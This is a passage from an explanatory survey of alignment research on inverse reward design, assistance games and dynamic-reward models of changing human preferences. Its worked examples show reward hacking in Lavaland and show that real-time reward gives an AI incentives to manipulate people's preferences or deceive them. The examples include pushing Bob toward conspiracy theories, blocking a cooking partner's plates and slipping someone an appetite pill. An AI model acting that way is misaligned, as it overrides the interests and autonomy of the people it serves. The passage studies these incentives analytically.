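A robot that takes the proxy literally drives through the lava. So does a robot that maximises expected reward under the posterior, because the lava route has an expected reward of −7 and the detour −8. As in the paperclip game, this second robot acts on the mean of its belief and ignores how spread out the belief is. If the prior had allowed for a penalty of 100, the mean would have favoured the detour, but training provides no evidence about which prior is right.

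Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine IRD with risk-averse planning. The robot samples reward functions from the posterior and picks the trajectory with the best worst-case score, which here is the detour.

The result of worst-case planning depends on where the zero point is. Suppose the robot scores each route relative to the lava route. The lava route then scores 0 under both hypotheses, while the detour scores −6 if lava is harmless and +4 if it isn't. The detour now has the lower worst case, so the robot drives into the lava. The researchers compared three reference points, and the typical feature counts from training worked best in a preliminary test. With that reference point, the robot in this example takes the detour again. The researchers expect the best reference point to vary from case to case.

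They also found that taking the worst case separately at each step was much more robust than taking it once for the whole trajectory. They suspect this is because the posterior sample is small. The whole-trajectory version needs a single sampled reward function that assigns low reward to every dangerous terrain.

### The Lavaland experiments

The researchers tested the method on randomly generated grid maps, which they called Lavaland. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 5% lava, with the rest split between dirt and grass in roughly the same ratio. They measured how often the robot entered a lava cell, comparing IRD under each approximation with a robot that optimised the proxy literally. There were four conditions:

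- **Side effects.** The robot has a feature for each terrain, including lava, but lava never appears in training.
- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors identify the terrain and always agree in training. In the test, lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
- **Raw observations.** The robot has no feature for lava. Each terrain produces a noisy pattern of 50 numbers, and the researchers fitted the proxy to 1,000 examples of the safe terrains.
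- **Classifier.** The robot first classifies each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy scores the label.

IRD with risk-averse planning entered lava less often than the literal robot and avoided it reliably in the first two conditions. In the second, the robot couldn't tell from the training data which sensor the designer cared about, so it went to a target that both sensors indicated. The results with raw observations were similar. All the methods did considerably worse with the classifier, which was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target.

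These experiments test the inference and the planning more than the assumption about designers, because no person wrote a reward function. The researchers picked the proxy at random in the first two conditions and used a fixed set of values in the others. They also list several limitations. A risk-averse robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward function would come close to the intended one, and the posterior would be spread over wrong reward functions. The model of the designer also doesn't allow for systematic mistakes.

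### More proxies and better questions

People did write the rewards in a follow-up by Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. Engineers usually tune one reward function until it works in every training environment, and fixing one environment often breaks another. In independent reward design, the designer writes a separate proxy for each environment, and the robot combines them:

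P(θ | all proxies) ∝ P(θ) × P(θ̃₁ | θ, M̃₁) × … × P(θ̃_N | θ, M̃_N).

Thirty people used sliders to design rewards for five grid maps, and sixty did so for a robot arm moving around a table, a vase and a person. Averaged over the two studies, designing a separate reward for each environment (independent design) took 51.4% less time than designing one reward for all of them and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. The robot planned with the posterior mean of the reward, so these gains didn't come from risk aversion. Independent design still had lower regret when the researchers applied the same inference to the single reward, so the gains didn't come only from treating the proxies as evidence.

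Follow-up studies on grid maps, with 80 participants each, found that independent design did better when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types, and about the same when each contained two or all five. With two types, the trade-off is easy, and with five, the designer has to consider them all at once under either method. The time saving was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, although regret was lower with independent design for every number of maps.

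Another way to get more evidence is to ask the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a user training an agent to buy plane tickets. Her proxy penalises price and layovers, and the agent correctly buys a nonstop ticket for $7. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and IRD can't infer that she dislikes them, because it learns from her proxy only that the $7 flight was the best one available.

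The agent can find out by having her choose between two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't want either, but she would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight, so she picks the second. A perfect designer choosing once from n proxies reveals only which is best, while a series of pairwise choices can reveal her whole ranking. With four proxies, a single choice has 4 possible results, while there are 24 possible rankings.

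The method selects the question whose answer should most reduce the agent's uncertainty about θ, measured by expected information gain. In simulations, as few as five small questions, even randomly chosen, led to better decisions in new environments than full IRD, and actively chosen questions did better still. The agent could also infer a nonlinear intended reward from simple questions about linear rewards. But when the inference wrongly assumed that the intended reward was linear, the agent became confident and still chose badly. A program supplied all the answers, using the same model of human error that the inference assumed, so it remains unclear how well real designers would answer.

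Neither extension helps with the lava. If no training environment contains lava, every proxy and every answer is compatible with every possible penalty for it. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the AI could also choose the environments it asks about.

### How much a proxy can convey

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a more general reason to doubt that a reward written in advance will be enough. They also treat the proxy as a random variable that carries limited information about the intended reward. In their model, a very capable agent learns how its environment works and then maximises the proxy, which scores outcomes and not the actions that led to them. They call the result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold no higher than what an agent could achieve with a policy chosen with no information.

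Under their assumptions, a proxy avoids catastrophe only if the number of bits it carries about the intended reward is at least

D / p.

Here, D grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, and p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If p is tiny, any one safe outcome will probably be unattainable, so the proxy has to identify a long list of alternatives. For a coding agent that manages a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

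They don't discuss IRD, but the argument applies to part of it. IRD changes how the AI interprets the designer's message without adding any bits to it. The posterior mean is a fixed reward function computed from that message, so an agent that maximises it is subject to the same bound when the assumptions hold.

The assumptions are strong, though. The main theorem requires that knowing the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. This does not hold in Lavaland, where a few weights determine the reward of every trajectory. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the number of bits would probably remain enormous for the coding agent. The severity of the problem therefore depends on how well a few facts about someone's preferences predict the rest. Marklund and colleagues see two ways to reduce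 the risk: limiting the agent's capabilities, or updating the proxy continually as the designer watches the agent and answers its questions.

### IRD as an assistance game with one message

In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell describes IRD as a special case of the assistance game in which the human's only move is to "write down a proxy reward". The designer makes this move once, for the training environment M̃, and the AI then acts in a new environment. What she writes depends on θ, which is fixed and hidden from the AI. Her policy is P(θ̃ | θ, M̃). Because the modeller fixes this policy in advance, the AI faces an assistance POMDP.

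This also means the designer isn't trying to teach. She writes the reward for a robot that will take it literally, and the actual robot interprets it with that in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand "some of the apples are red". The sentence would still be true if all of them were red, but a speaker who meant "all" would normally have said so.

In this game, the AI's best response to a single message is to plan on the posterior mean. Risk-averse, worst-case planning is an extra precaution from outside the game, for when the prior might be wrong about things the message doesn't cover.

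### Whose θ?

IRD estimates the designer's θ at the time she wrote the proxy. Suppose she works for the company that makes Alice's dinner assistant, and wrote its reward function with a group of test households in mind. With enough evidence, IRD could recover what she intended for those households, but Alice's preferences played no part in producing the proxy. The designer may have intended the assistant to do whatever its user wants. Even a perfect inference would then establish only that the assistant should serve Alice's θ, and the assistant would still have to learn what that θ is from Alice.

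The user studies by Ratner and colleagues show how easily the person who writes a reward can differ from the person whose intended reward is inferred from it. The researchers showed participants a trajectory generated by a hidden reward function and asked them to reproduce it, rather than asking how they would like the robot to move. This made it possible to measure regret. The method therefore recovered the researchers' θ from proxies that the participants wrote.

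The designer may also want something different later. Suppose the engineer wrote her proxy in January, when she wanted the penalty for grass to be 3. By March she no longer cares much about the lawn, and she writes a second proxy for the same map with a penalty of 1. Independent reward design multiplies the probabilities of the two proxies under each possible penalty. The product is 0.44 × 0.06 for a penalty of 3 and 0.06 × 0.44 for a penalty of 1. The robot therefore gives each penalty a probability of 50%, although the engineer was sure of what she wanted both times.

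The formula assumes that both proxies are imperfect attempts to express one θ, so it can only account for their disagreement as error. A model in which θ can change could infer that she now wants the penalty for grass to be 1. That model still would not settle which of her two preferences should govern a job she gave the robot in January that it is still doing in March.

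## Changing preferences and normative ambiguity

Once a person's θ can change, it matters what causes the change. Alice may lose her taste for salad because winter has come, regardless of what her assistant does, or because the assistant keeps recommending burgers. The assistant only has to track the first kind of change, but in the second case its actions help determine which reward function she will have.

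### Change that happens anyway

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists cultural drift, generational change and abrupt changes in the environment as sources of change that don't depend on any particular AI. A system that ties people closely to their past preferences will fit them less well as these changes accumulate.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study an assistance game with this kind of change. Before play starts, nature (game theorists' name for whatever settles the facts that no player controls) fixes a list of reward parameters θ₁, …, θ_T, one for each of T rounds. Each round has three steps:

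1. The human sees θ_t and acts.
2. The assistant sees her action, but not θ_t, and responds.
3. Both receive the reward r(a_H, a_A; θ_t), a number between 0 and 1.

The list can change arbitrarily from one entry to the next, but it can't depend on what the players do. The game is simpler than Hadfield-Menell's in two respects: no world state carries over between rounds, and the assistant observes the reward.

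The researchers measure success by assistance regret, which compares the players with the best fixed pair of policies they could have chosen in hindsight:

α × max over (π_H, π_A) of Σ r(π_H, π_A; θ_t) − Σ r(actual play in round t; θ_t).

The human's policy π_H gives an action for each value of the reward parameters θ, so even a fixed pair of human and robot policies can respond to changing tastes. The human's policy works like a code, such as "if I want salad, I put out a fork". The number α sets how much of the best pair's reward the players have to achieve.

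With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, the researchers give efficient learning algorithms for both players whose regret grows no faster than roughly T^{3/4}. The regret per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the players earn at least about 63% of what the best pair would have earned. If they agree beforehand on a code for announcing policy changes, the growth rate falls to roughly √T. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too, one that rarely changes its plan, while the assistant's algorithm adapts quickly when it does.

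It also requires nature to fix the list of θ_t in advance. Suppose Alice may want salad, soup or a burger in each round, and can signal only by putting out a fork or a spoon. The players earn 1 when the assistant serves the dish she wants and 0 otherwise. In hindsight, the best fixed code ignores the dish she wanted least often, so it succeeds in at least two thirds of the rounds. Now suppose nature chooses each θ_t in response to the earlier rounds. For each signal, the assistant can serve at most one dish with probability above one half. Since there are only two signals, at least one of the three dishes has no more than an even chance of being served whichever signal Alice sends, and nature can make her want that dish. Over 300 rounds, the best fixed code earns at least 200, while the players can expect at most 150. The gap grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, so learning for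 longer does not close it.

This example has α = 1, and 63% of 200 is less than 150, so it doesn't contradict the weaker guarantee. But with five dishes and four signals, the same argument shows that the weaker guarantee fails too, because 63.2% of four fifths is slightly more than one half. Alice is not an adversary, and her tastes could respond to her assistant without making its job as hard as possible. Still, a guarantee that assumes her tastes change independently of the AI's actions doesn't automatically hold when those actions influence them.

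### Noticing a switch

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk et al., 2026) considers a person whose preferences switch at most K times in T rounds and stay fixed between switches. The assistant makes a mistake whenever its action isn't the best one under her current preferences. It can learn by asking questions before it acts and from her corrections afterwards.

An assistant that is confident in its answer has no reason to ask. Liang and colleagues prove that if such an assistant also ignores corrections, its expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T. If the assistant instead updates after its first mistake, it makes at most one mistake per switch.

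The proof of the first part uses a single switch at a random time. Suppose Alice wants salad until some evening and burgers from then on, and the switch is equally likely to happen on any of 100 evenings. Without corrections, the assistant's plan can't depend on when the switch happens. On evening t, salad is wrong with probability t/100 and a burger is wrong with probability 1 − t/100. The assistant does best by changing to burgers about halfway through, which leads to 25 mistakes on average, compared with at most one mistake with corrections.

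The first half of the result depends on the assistant being unable to ask questions. But an assistant whose model allowed Alice's preferences to change would become less sure of them as the weeks passed, and could ask her again before ordering. The original assistant makes so many mistakes partly because it treats an old answer as permanent. The second half depends on Alice correcting every mistake, truthfully and clearly enough to identify the right action.

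Liang and colleagues also tested assistants on simulated users, 40 of them in household tasks and 20 in online shopping. The assistants learned one set of preferences, the researchers replaced it with another, and the assistants had a chance to adapt before a final test without feedback. These are the success rates in that final test:

| Assistant | Household tasks | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
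| No memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Both | 68.8% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the assistant that could only ask questions did worse than the one that remembered nothing. Once it had stored confident notes about a user, it stopped asking, even after the notes became wrong. These tasks reversed users' preferences by design, so old notes were especially misleading.

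Both studies evaluate each round by what the person wants in that round. That seems right when someone's favourite drink changes from Coke to Sprite, but it is less obviously right when the assistant caused the change.

### A model of change that the AI can cause

The dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues covers this case. It is a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, in which T gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next θ. The person's reactions are part of T rather than the moves of a second player, and the AI knows her current θ.

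The AI can affect θ through what it tells Alice or by changing the world in a way that affects θ later. An assistant that fills her freezer with burgers may change her tastes without mentioning the burgers. Carroll and colleagues call the reward parameter uninfluenceable if the AI's choice of policy makes no difference to how θ is likely to develop. The list that nature fixes in advance has this property, so the same model covers changes the AI can influence and those it can't.

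Each R_θ can also score steps that happen while the person has some other θ. Monday's Alice can have an opinion about Friday's burger. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises

E_π[R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + … + R_θ(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)].

The subscript θ has no time index, so one function scores the whole course of events even if the person's own reward parameter changes.

### The definition of normative ambiguity

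A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if there is no policy π that is optimal with respect to every θ in Θ. In symbols, no π satisfies

π ∈ argmax_{π′} E_{π′}[Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})] for all θ ∈ Θ.

Here, Θ contains only reachable reward parameters. A parameter θ is reachable if it has positive probability at some step under at least one policy.

Different scores don't have to produce ambiguity. In the dinner example, suppose Alice's weight on health could only move between 0.9 and 0.6. At 0.9, the salad would be worth 7.5 and the burger 1.8. At 0.6, they would be worth 6.0 and 4.2. Always ordering salad would be best under both weights. Ambiguity appears only if her weight on health can also fall below 6/13, or about 0.46, where the burger scores higher than the salad.

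The definition is binary and doesn't measure how serious the conflict is. A problem counts as ambiguous even if the best policy under one θ is only a hundredth of a point below optimal under another, or if the conflicting θ has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring.

Reachability also depends on what the AI could do. Giving an AI a new means of persuasion may make new reward parameters reachable and turn an unambiguous problem into an ambiguous one, even if the AI never uses it. The restriction to reachable parameters leaves out versions of Alice that she could never become, such as a perfectly calm and fully informed one. Including them would not remove any ambiguity, because a policy would then have to be optimal for more reward functions.

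### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the definition with Bob, whose AI system can either expose him to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure puts him in the influenced state at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The world state never changes. Bob starts out natural, and his two reward functions are:

| Reward function | AI does nothing | AI influences Bob |
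|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each row applies at every step, whichever state Bob is in. Natural Bob wouldn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he came to believe in them, while influenced Bob would want to see them even if he stopped believing.

It is easy to check that no policy is best for both. Suppose that the AI influences Bob on k out of H steps (for a policy that acts at random, k is the expected number). The totals are

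- for natural Bob: 10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k
- for influenced Bob: −100(H − k) + 100k = 200k − 100H

Natural Bob's score is highest only when k = 0, and influenced Bob's only when k = H, so the two optimal policies choose different actions at every step. Over five steps, doing nothing scores 50 for natural Bob and −500 for influenced Bob, while constant influence scores −500 and 500. A compromise with two steps of influence scores −170 and −100, which is negative for both.

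This argument doesn't compare natural Bob's points with influenced Bob's. Multiplying every number in one row by a thousand would leave the problem ambiguous, because each function's best policy would stay the same. People who doubt that the scores of a person's different selves can be compared can therefore still accept that the conflict exists. Comparability matters only when someone tries to resolve the conflict by adding up the scores.

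The order of the numbers within each row matters. If influenced Bob gave −100 to both actions, he would be indifferent between all policies, so doing nothing would be optimal for both functions and the ambiguity would disappear. Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers as plausible answers Bob might give if asked, in each state, to rate the AI's possible actions. They offer the example as proof that such conflicts can exist, but it is little evidence of how common they are.

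### Influence compared with doing nothing

Calling the second action "influence" already assumes an answer to the question "compared with what?" Carroll and colleagues compare the AI's policy with an inaction policy, π_noop, under which it always does nothing. They define three terms:

- The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the sequence θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} under π_noop.
- A policy influences the person's reward function if it leads to a different distribution over that sequence.
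- A way of scoring the AI's behaviour creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the reward function.

If the AI does nothing, Bob is certain to stay natural, so any real chance of exposing him before the last step counts as influence. Whether the AI has an incentive to influence him depends on how its designers score it. It has none under natural Bob's reward function, because the only optimal policy leaves him alone. It does have one under influenced Bob's reward function and, over more than two steps, under real-time reward, which scores each step by the θ Bob has at the time.

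Carroll and colleagues define incentives for influence broadly. Some earlier definitions include only influence that helps the AI achieve its objective, but theirs also includes side effects. For example, if an AI were rewarded just for behaving unpredictably, its random actions might still change Bob's views, and this would count as an incentive for influence. Preventing a change also counts, so an assistant would be influencing Alice if it kept her interested in health food when she would naturally have lost interest over the winter.

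Influence isn't necessarily bad. Tutoring systems and therapy chatbots are meant partly to change people, and the definition of influence doesn't distinguish a good argument from a lie if both have the same effect on θ. The definition also requires a baseline of inaction, which can be hard to identify. A news feed has to show something, and in one of their examples Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. Normative ambiguity avoids this difficulty because its definition doesn't refer to inaction.

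### What more information can't settle

In Bob's case, the AI knows everything in the model, including his current θ, both reward functions and the effect of each action, but the conflict remains. If the AI had started out unsure whether Bob was natural or influenced, it could have learned by asking him which row of the table describes him now, but his answer would not have changed either row.

In the earlier dinner example, by contrast, the assistant had only one reward function to satisfy, so learning Alice's θ settled which meal to order.

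Inference can still correct a mistake about the functions. If the AI wrongly believes that influenced Bob would enjoy conspiracy theories, better evidence may show that both functions favour leaving him alone, in which case there was no real ambiguity. But if the functions are accurate and still conflict, the model contains nothing else the AI could measure to resolve the conflict.

An AI would have to learn all this before it could face the problem in this form. Carroll and colleagues sketch a method that relies on people resembling each other. Researchers would find people already in each cognitive state, learn a reward function for each state, and estimate from records of many people how they move between states. For example, they could learn influenced Bob's reward function from existing conspiracy theorists, without converting Bob. This assumes that the same state gives different people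 the same reward function, which may well be false. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would produce only Bob's table and the transition probabilities.

For this reason, Carroll and colleagues say that assuming full knowledge strengthens their conclusion. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reads their model similarly, arguing that once the model represents preference change explicitly, alignment is underdetermined without assumptions about which of the evolving preferences should count.

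Even if the AI asked Bob which of his two selves should decide, the model couldn't represent his answer, because its reward functions can't directly score a change from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues regard this as a limitation and suggest that a richer model could include preferences about these changes. Such a model could record that natural Bob objects to being turned into somebody else, but influenced Bob might object just as strongly to being turned back.

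### Hunger, moods and mistaken beliefs

A sceptic could reply that much of what this model treats as changing preferences isn't preference change. People can get hungry, have bad days and believe false things without changing what they care about.

The model is open to the objection because of how Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function. Informally, R_θ is the function that the best available reward-learning method would produce if applied to the person now. If the method would produce a different function later, the person's reward function counts as having changed, whatever the reason.

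The objection is right about hunger. Suppose dinner is worth 5 to Alice when she is hungry and −5 when she is full, and the modeller puts hunger in θ. R_θ takes no account of which θ Alice has at the time, so hungry Alice's function gives dinner 5 even when she has already eaten, and full Alice's function gives it −5 even when she is starving. Always serving dinner is best under the first function and never serving it is best under the second, so the problem counts as ambiguous. But Alice would say at any time that she wants dinner when she is hungry and not when she is full. If the modeller moves hunger into the world state s, a single reward function can express this and the ambiguity disappears.

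A person's condition belongs in the state s if the different versions of that person agree about what the AI should do in each condition. Natural and influenced Bob don't agree, since each rejects the other's policy for both conditions.

Beliefs are a harder case, and they leave Bob's example open to challenge. Perhaps he always wants to see things that are true and important, and has come to believe that conspiracy theories are both. The modeller could then put his beliefs in s and score each step by what he would want if his beliefs were accurate. If the theories are false, the AI should leave him alone.

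Carroll and colleagues point out that modelling beliefs separately in this way still involves a normative choice. If the AI's score depends on Bob's satisfaction given what he actually believes, the AI can raise its score by deceiving him, so someone has to decide to use correct beliefs instead. Most people would find that decision easy when the facts are clear, but it doesn't help with disagreements that aren't about facts. Alice may know exactly the same things about burgers on Monday and Friday and still give different weights to health and taste.

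### One true reward function?

A more ambitious objection is that Alice does have a true reward function, despite Carroll and colleagues' doubts, and that it determines how much her Monday and Friday wishes should each count. Their main reply is that an AI would have no reliable way to learn this function. They consider two ways the AI might try.

The first is to infer Alice's reward function from her inconsistent behaviour by accounting for her errors, which requires a model of them. A common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that she picks option a with a probability proportional to exp(β R(a)), the same form that inverse reward design uses for designers. An Alice with reward function R and β = 1 would then make every choice with the same probabilities as an Alice with reward function −R and β = −1, who tends to choose whatever is worse for her, because β R(a) is the same number in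 both cases. We could not tell them apart from any amount of data on their choices.

Nobody would take the second Alice seriously, but we need a reason other than her choices to rule her out. Carroll and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2019) to support the claim that learning human biases is impossible in general. As the title indicates, preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Methods that try to learn biases and rewards together have had difficulty even under favourable assumptions.

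The same problem comes up in less absurd cases. Alice may care about her health as much as ever and have given in to temptation on Friday, or she may have changed her mind. An AI that uses the first explanation will treat Friday's request as an error and refuse the burger, while one that uses the second will order it. Further evidence, such as Alice regretting every burger the next morning, might favour the first explanation, but only if the AI assumes that her regret is a better guide to what she wants than her appetite was. The AI's theory of which choices are errors therefore largely determines which of Alice's preferences it serves.

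The second way is to ask Alice under conditions in which she would make no errors. Firth (1952) imagined an ideal observer who is omniscient, and Yudkowsky (2004) appealed to what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can put an actual person in such a state. The AI would have to guess what Alice would say in that state, which again requires a theory of her errors.

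These replies don't prove that there is no true reward function. Carroll and colleagues use "full knowledge" to mean knowing what the person would say in each cognitive state she could reach. Someone who believes in a true reward function can answer that this leaves out the most important fact, namely which reward function is true, and that the apparent normative ambiguity is ordinary uncertainty about that fact. On that view, the AI is again in an assistance game with one fixed, hidden θ, but it still can't learn much about θ from Friday's request for the burger without some idea of whether the request was a mistake.

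## Does adding the current reward parameter to the state settle the evaluation?

Normative ambiguity arises because a DR-MDP contains a family of reward functions and doesn't specify which to use. A modeller could try to remove this ambiguity by adding the current reward parameter θ to the state and writing a single reward function over the larger state.

### One reward function over (s, θ)

The transition function of a DR-MDP already covers the augmented state (s_t, θ_t), so it can stay as it is. A single function replaces the family R_θ:

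R(s_t, θ_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}).

Adding the current reward parameter to the state produces an ordinary MDP. With finitely many states, actions and steps, it always has an optimal policy, and standard algorithms can find one. Carroll and colleagues point out that any MDP is a DR-MDP with only one reward function, so it can't be normatively ambiguous.

Adding a variable to the state has solved similar problems before. Adding the number of burgers Alice had eaten that week let one reward function express that she regrets the second burger. Adding her hunger let one function express that she wants dinner only when she is hungry, and nobody thinks we must choose between hungry Alice's preferences and full Alice's. The same might be true of Alice on Monday and Alice on Friday. She wants salad in one frame of mind and a burger in another, and a good assistant gives her whichever she wants at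 the time. The AI would also account for its own influence when planning, since the transition function describes how its actions change θ.

Carroll and colleagues reply with a dilemma:

1. The new reward function has to give each step a single number, even when the person's different reward functions disagree about that step.
2. Either the augmented model comes with a rule for choosing the number, or it doesn't.
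3. If it does, the most natural rule is to use θ_t, the reward parameter that the person has when the step begins. This is only one possible rule, and it can give the AI a reason to change what people want.
4. If it doesn't, someone still has to choose the number, which is the problem that the DR-MDP already had.

They accept that the augmented model has an optimum but argue that this optimum depends on a choice that the state doesn't determine. The third premise is the easiest to reject, because someone could agree that the model implies this rule and still think the rule is correct.

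### Judging each step by the current θ

The rule in the third premise is real-time reward. It gives a course of events the score

U_RT = R_{θ₀}(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_{θ₁}(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_{θ_{H−1}}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H).

Its appeal is that it evaluates each moment by the reward parameter the person has at that moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning already use something close to it. Their reward is usually a click or another sign of engagement, which depends on the user's state of mind at the time.

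The rule goes wrong for Bob, whom the AI can expose to conspiracy theories. Natural Bob gives 10 to a step on which the AI does nothing and −100 to a step of exposure, while influenced Bob gives −100 and 100. Bob starts out natural, so doing nothing for H steps earns 10H. Constant exposure earns −100 on the first step and 100 on each later one:

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200.

| Steps | Always do nothing | Always influence |
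|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influence wins from H = 3. Waiting before the first exposure only reduces the gain, and stopping early earns −100 from influenced Bob. (A table in the appendix by Carroll and colleagues lists influence as optimal at every horizon in this example, but the calculation agrees with their main text, which puts the threshold at more than two steps.)

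Natural Bob objects to the later exposures as much as to the first. The DR-MDP includes both his reward of −100 for each later exposure and influenced Bob's reward of 100. Under real-time reward, only the 100 counts, because Bob has already been influenced by then.

Even when the parameter is only hunger, the assistant can gain by manipulating it. Suppose dinner is worth 5 to Alice when she is hungry, doing nothing is worth 0, and the assistant can slip her an appetite pill at a penalty of 1. Each time she is full, it can make her hungry again and serve another dinner, for a net gain of 4. The modeller could prevent this by giving the pill a larger penalty, but would have to know that Alice doesn't want to be made hungry. Including hunger in the state doesn't provide that information.

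Carroll and colleagues also describe a more realistic setting, based on the cooking game Overcooked. A human and a robot make soup together, and each soup takes three onions and one delivery. Besides the score, the human gets θ points for each onion she puts in a pot and 1 − θ points for each soup she delivers. Each onion moves θ halfway to 1 and each delivery moves it halfway to 0, so doing either task makes her like it more. With θ = 0, she can earn 1 bonus point per soup by making the deliveries, but with θ = 1, she can earn 3 by handling the onions. Under real-time reward, the robot therefore has a reason to block the plates until she gives up and starts carrying onions.

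A finished soup is worth 25 points, so if the blocking makes the pair lose one soup, they need about 13 more soups to make up for it. The robot therefore has reason to block only if it expects a fairly long game.

### What happens over long horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove that for one class of problems, which they call 2-reward DR-MDPs, a long enough horizon always makes influence worthwhile under real-time reward. These problems have two reward parameters, and every action has a deterministic outcome. The person starts with θ₁ and can switch to θ₂ only if the AI takes a particular influence action in a state it can reach. She can never switch back.

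The theorem compares the average real-time reward per step as the number of steps goes to infinity. Suppose the problem is finite and some policy earns a higher average after the switch than any policy can earn without causing it. Then, for every sufficiently long horizon, all optimal policies cause the switch. If doing nothing would have left θ₁ in place, real-time reward creates an incentive for influence.

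The proof can be sketched in four steps:

1. Let the AI take the shortest route to the state where it can influence the person, cause the switch, and then follow the better policy. The route has a fixed length, so the reward that the AI gives up along the way doesn't grow with H.
2. In a finite problem without chance, a policy that chooses by the current augmented state eventually repeats a cycle. Its long-run average is the average over that cycle, whatever happened earlier.
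3. Call the difference between the two averages g. Over H steps, the influencing policy leads the best non-influencing one by at least gH − C, where the constant C covers the cost of the route and any unfinished cycles.
4. Once H is greater than C / g, the lead is positive, so no policy that leaves θ₁ in place can be optimal.

Bob's example falls outside the theorem because he goes back to being natural when the AI stops. If one exposure converted him permanently, the theorem would apply. His average would be 100 after the switch and at most 10 without it, and influencing him would again be optimal for H ≥ 3.

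The conditions don't limit how strongly the person may object beforehand. If natural Bob assigned the first exposure a reward of −1,000,000, real-time reward would still favour converting him when the horizon is 11,113 steps or longer. A permanent gain outweighs any finite objection to a single step if the horizon is long enough.

The difference between the averages matters because, when they are equal, the best policy can keep changing as the horizon grows. In another example by Carroll and colleagues, influence earns 1 on every step, while the alternative earns a small amount ε on the first step and then alternates between 2 and 0. Both average 1. Over three steps, influence earns 3 and the alternative 2 + ε; over four, influence earns 4 and the alternative 4 + ε. The best policy continues to alternate as steps are added. In a further example, where the benefits of influence wear off, influence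 is the better policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and the worse one for all others.

An AI with a short horizon can still have an incentive to influence people, because some influence increases reward immediately. Clickbait, for example, can raise engagement now but make users distrust later recommendations, a harm that appears only over a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence.

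### Other rewards for the same state

A defender of the augmented state can drop real-time reward and keep the state. The reward function may depend on θ_t and θ_{t+1} in any way the modeller likes. It could judge each step by the θ that the person has afterwards, or by one favoured θ throughout, or it could subtract a penalty c whenever θ changes. Here is how five such functions score a single step that starts with natural Bob:

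| How the reward judges the step | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| By θ before the step | 10 | −100 |
| By θ after the step | 10 | 100 |
| Always by natural Bob's θ | 10 | −100 |
| Always by influenced Bob's θ | −100 | 100 |
| By θ before the step, minus c for a change | 10 | −100 − c |

The first two functions already disagree at H = 1. The AI should leave Bob alone if we judge the step by θ before it, but should convert him if we judge it by θ afterwards, because he will approve once converted. All five functions use the same augmented states, actions and transition probabilities, and all are Markov because each depends only on the current step. Neither the transition model nor the Markov property can therefore determine which function is right.

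Someone might defend the first function by arguing that Bob is natural when the AI acts, so the AI needs his permission. But by the time he thinks about what he has seen, he is influenced, so the second function seems better if the reward should measure how he feels about the result. The modeller has to bring these reasons about permission and experience to the model.

A fixed penalty for changing θ protects Bob only if the horizon is short. With a penalty of c, constant influence earns 100H − 200 − c over H steps. If c = 1,000, influence earns 100 over 13 steps, less than the 130 for doing nothing, but over 14 steps it earns 200 against 140. The penalty also applies to changes that the AI didn't cause, so an assistant with this reward function would have a reason to stop Alice from losing her taste for salad in winter. The modeller could penalise only changes that differ from what would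 have happened under inaction, but would then have to decide what counts as inaction.

A similar choice comes up in research on people's moral judgements. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks whether an AI should follow the preferences people revealed most recently, their earlier ones, or some combination. In two groups of participants, the models of their preferences became less random and used fewer features in later sessions. The participants may have stopped considering all the information, which would favour their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favour the later ones. A record of their preferences in each session doesn't show which explanation is right.

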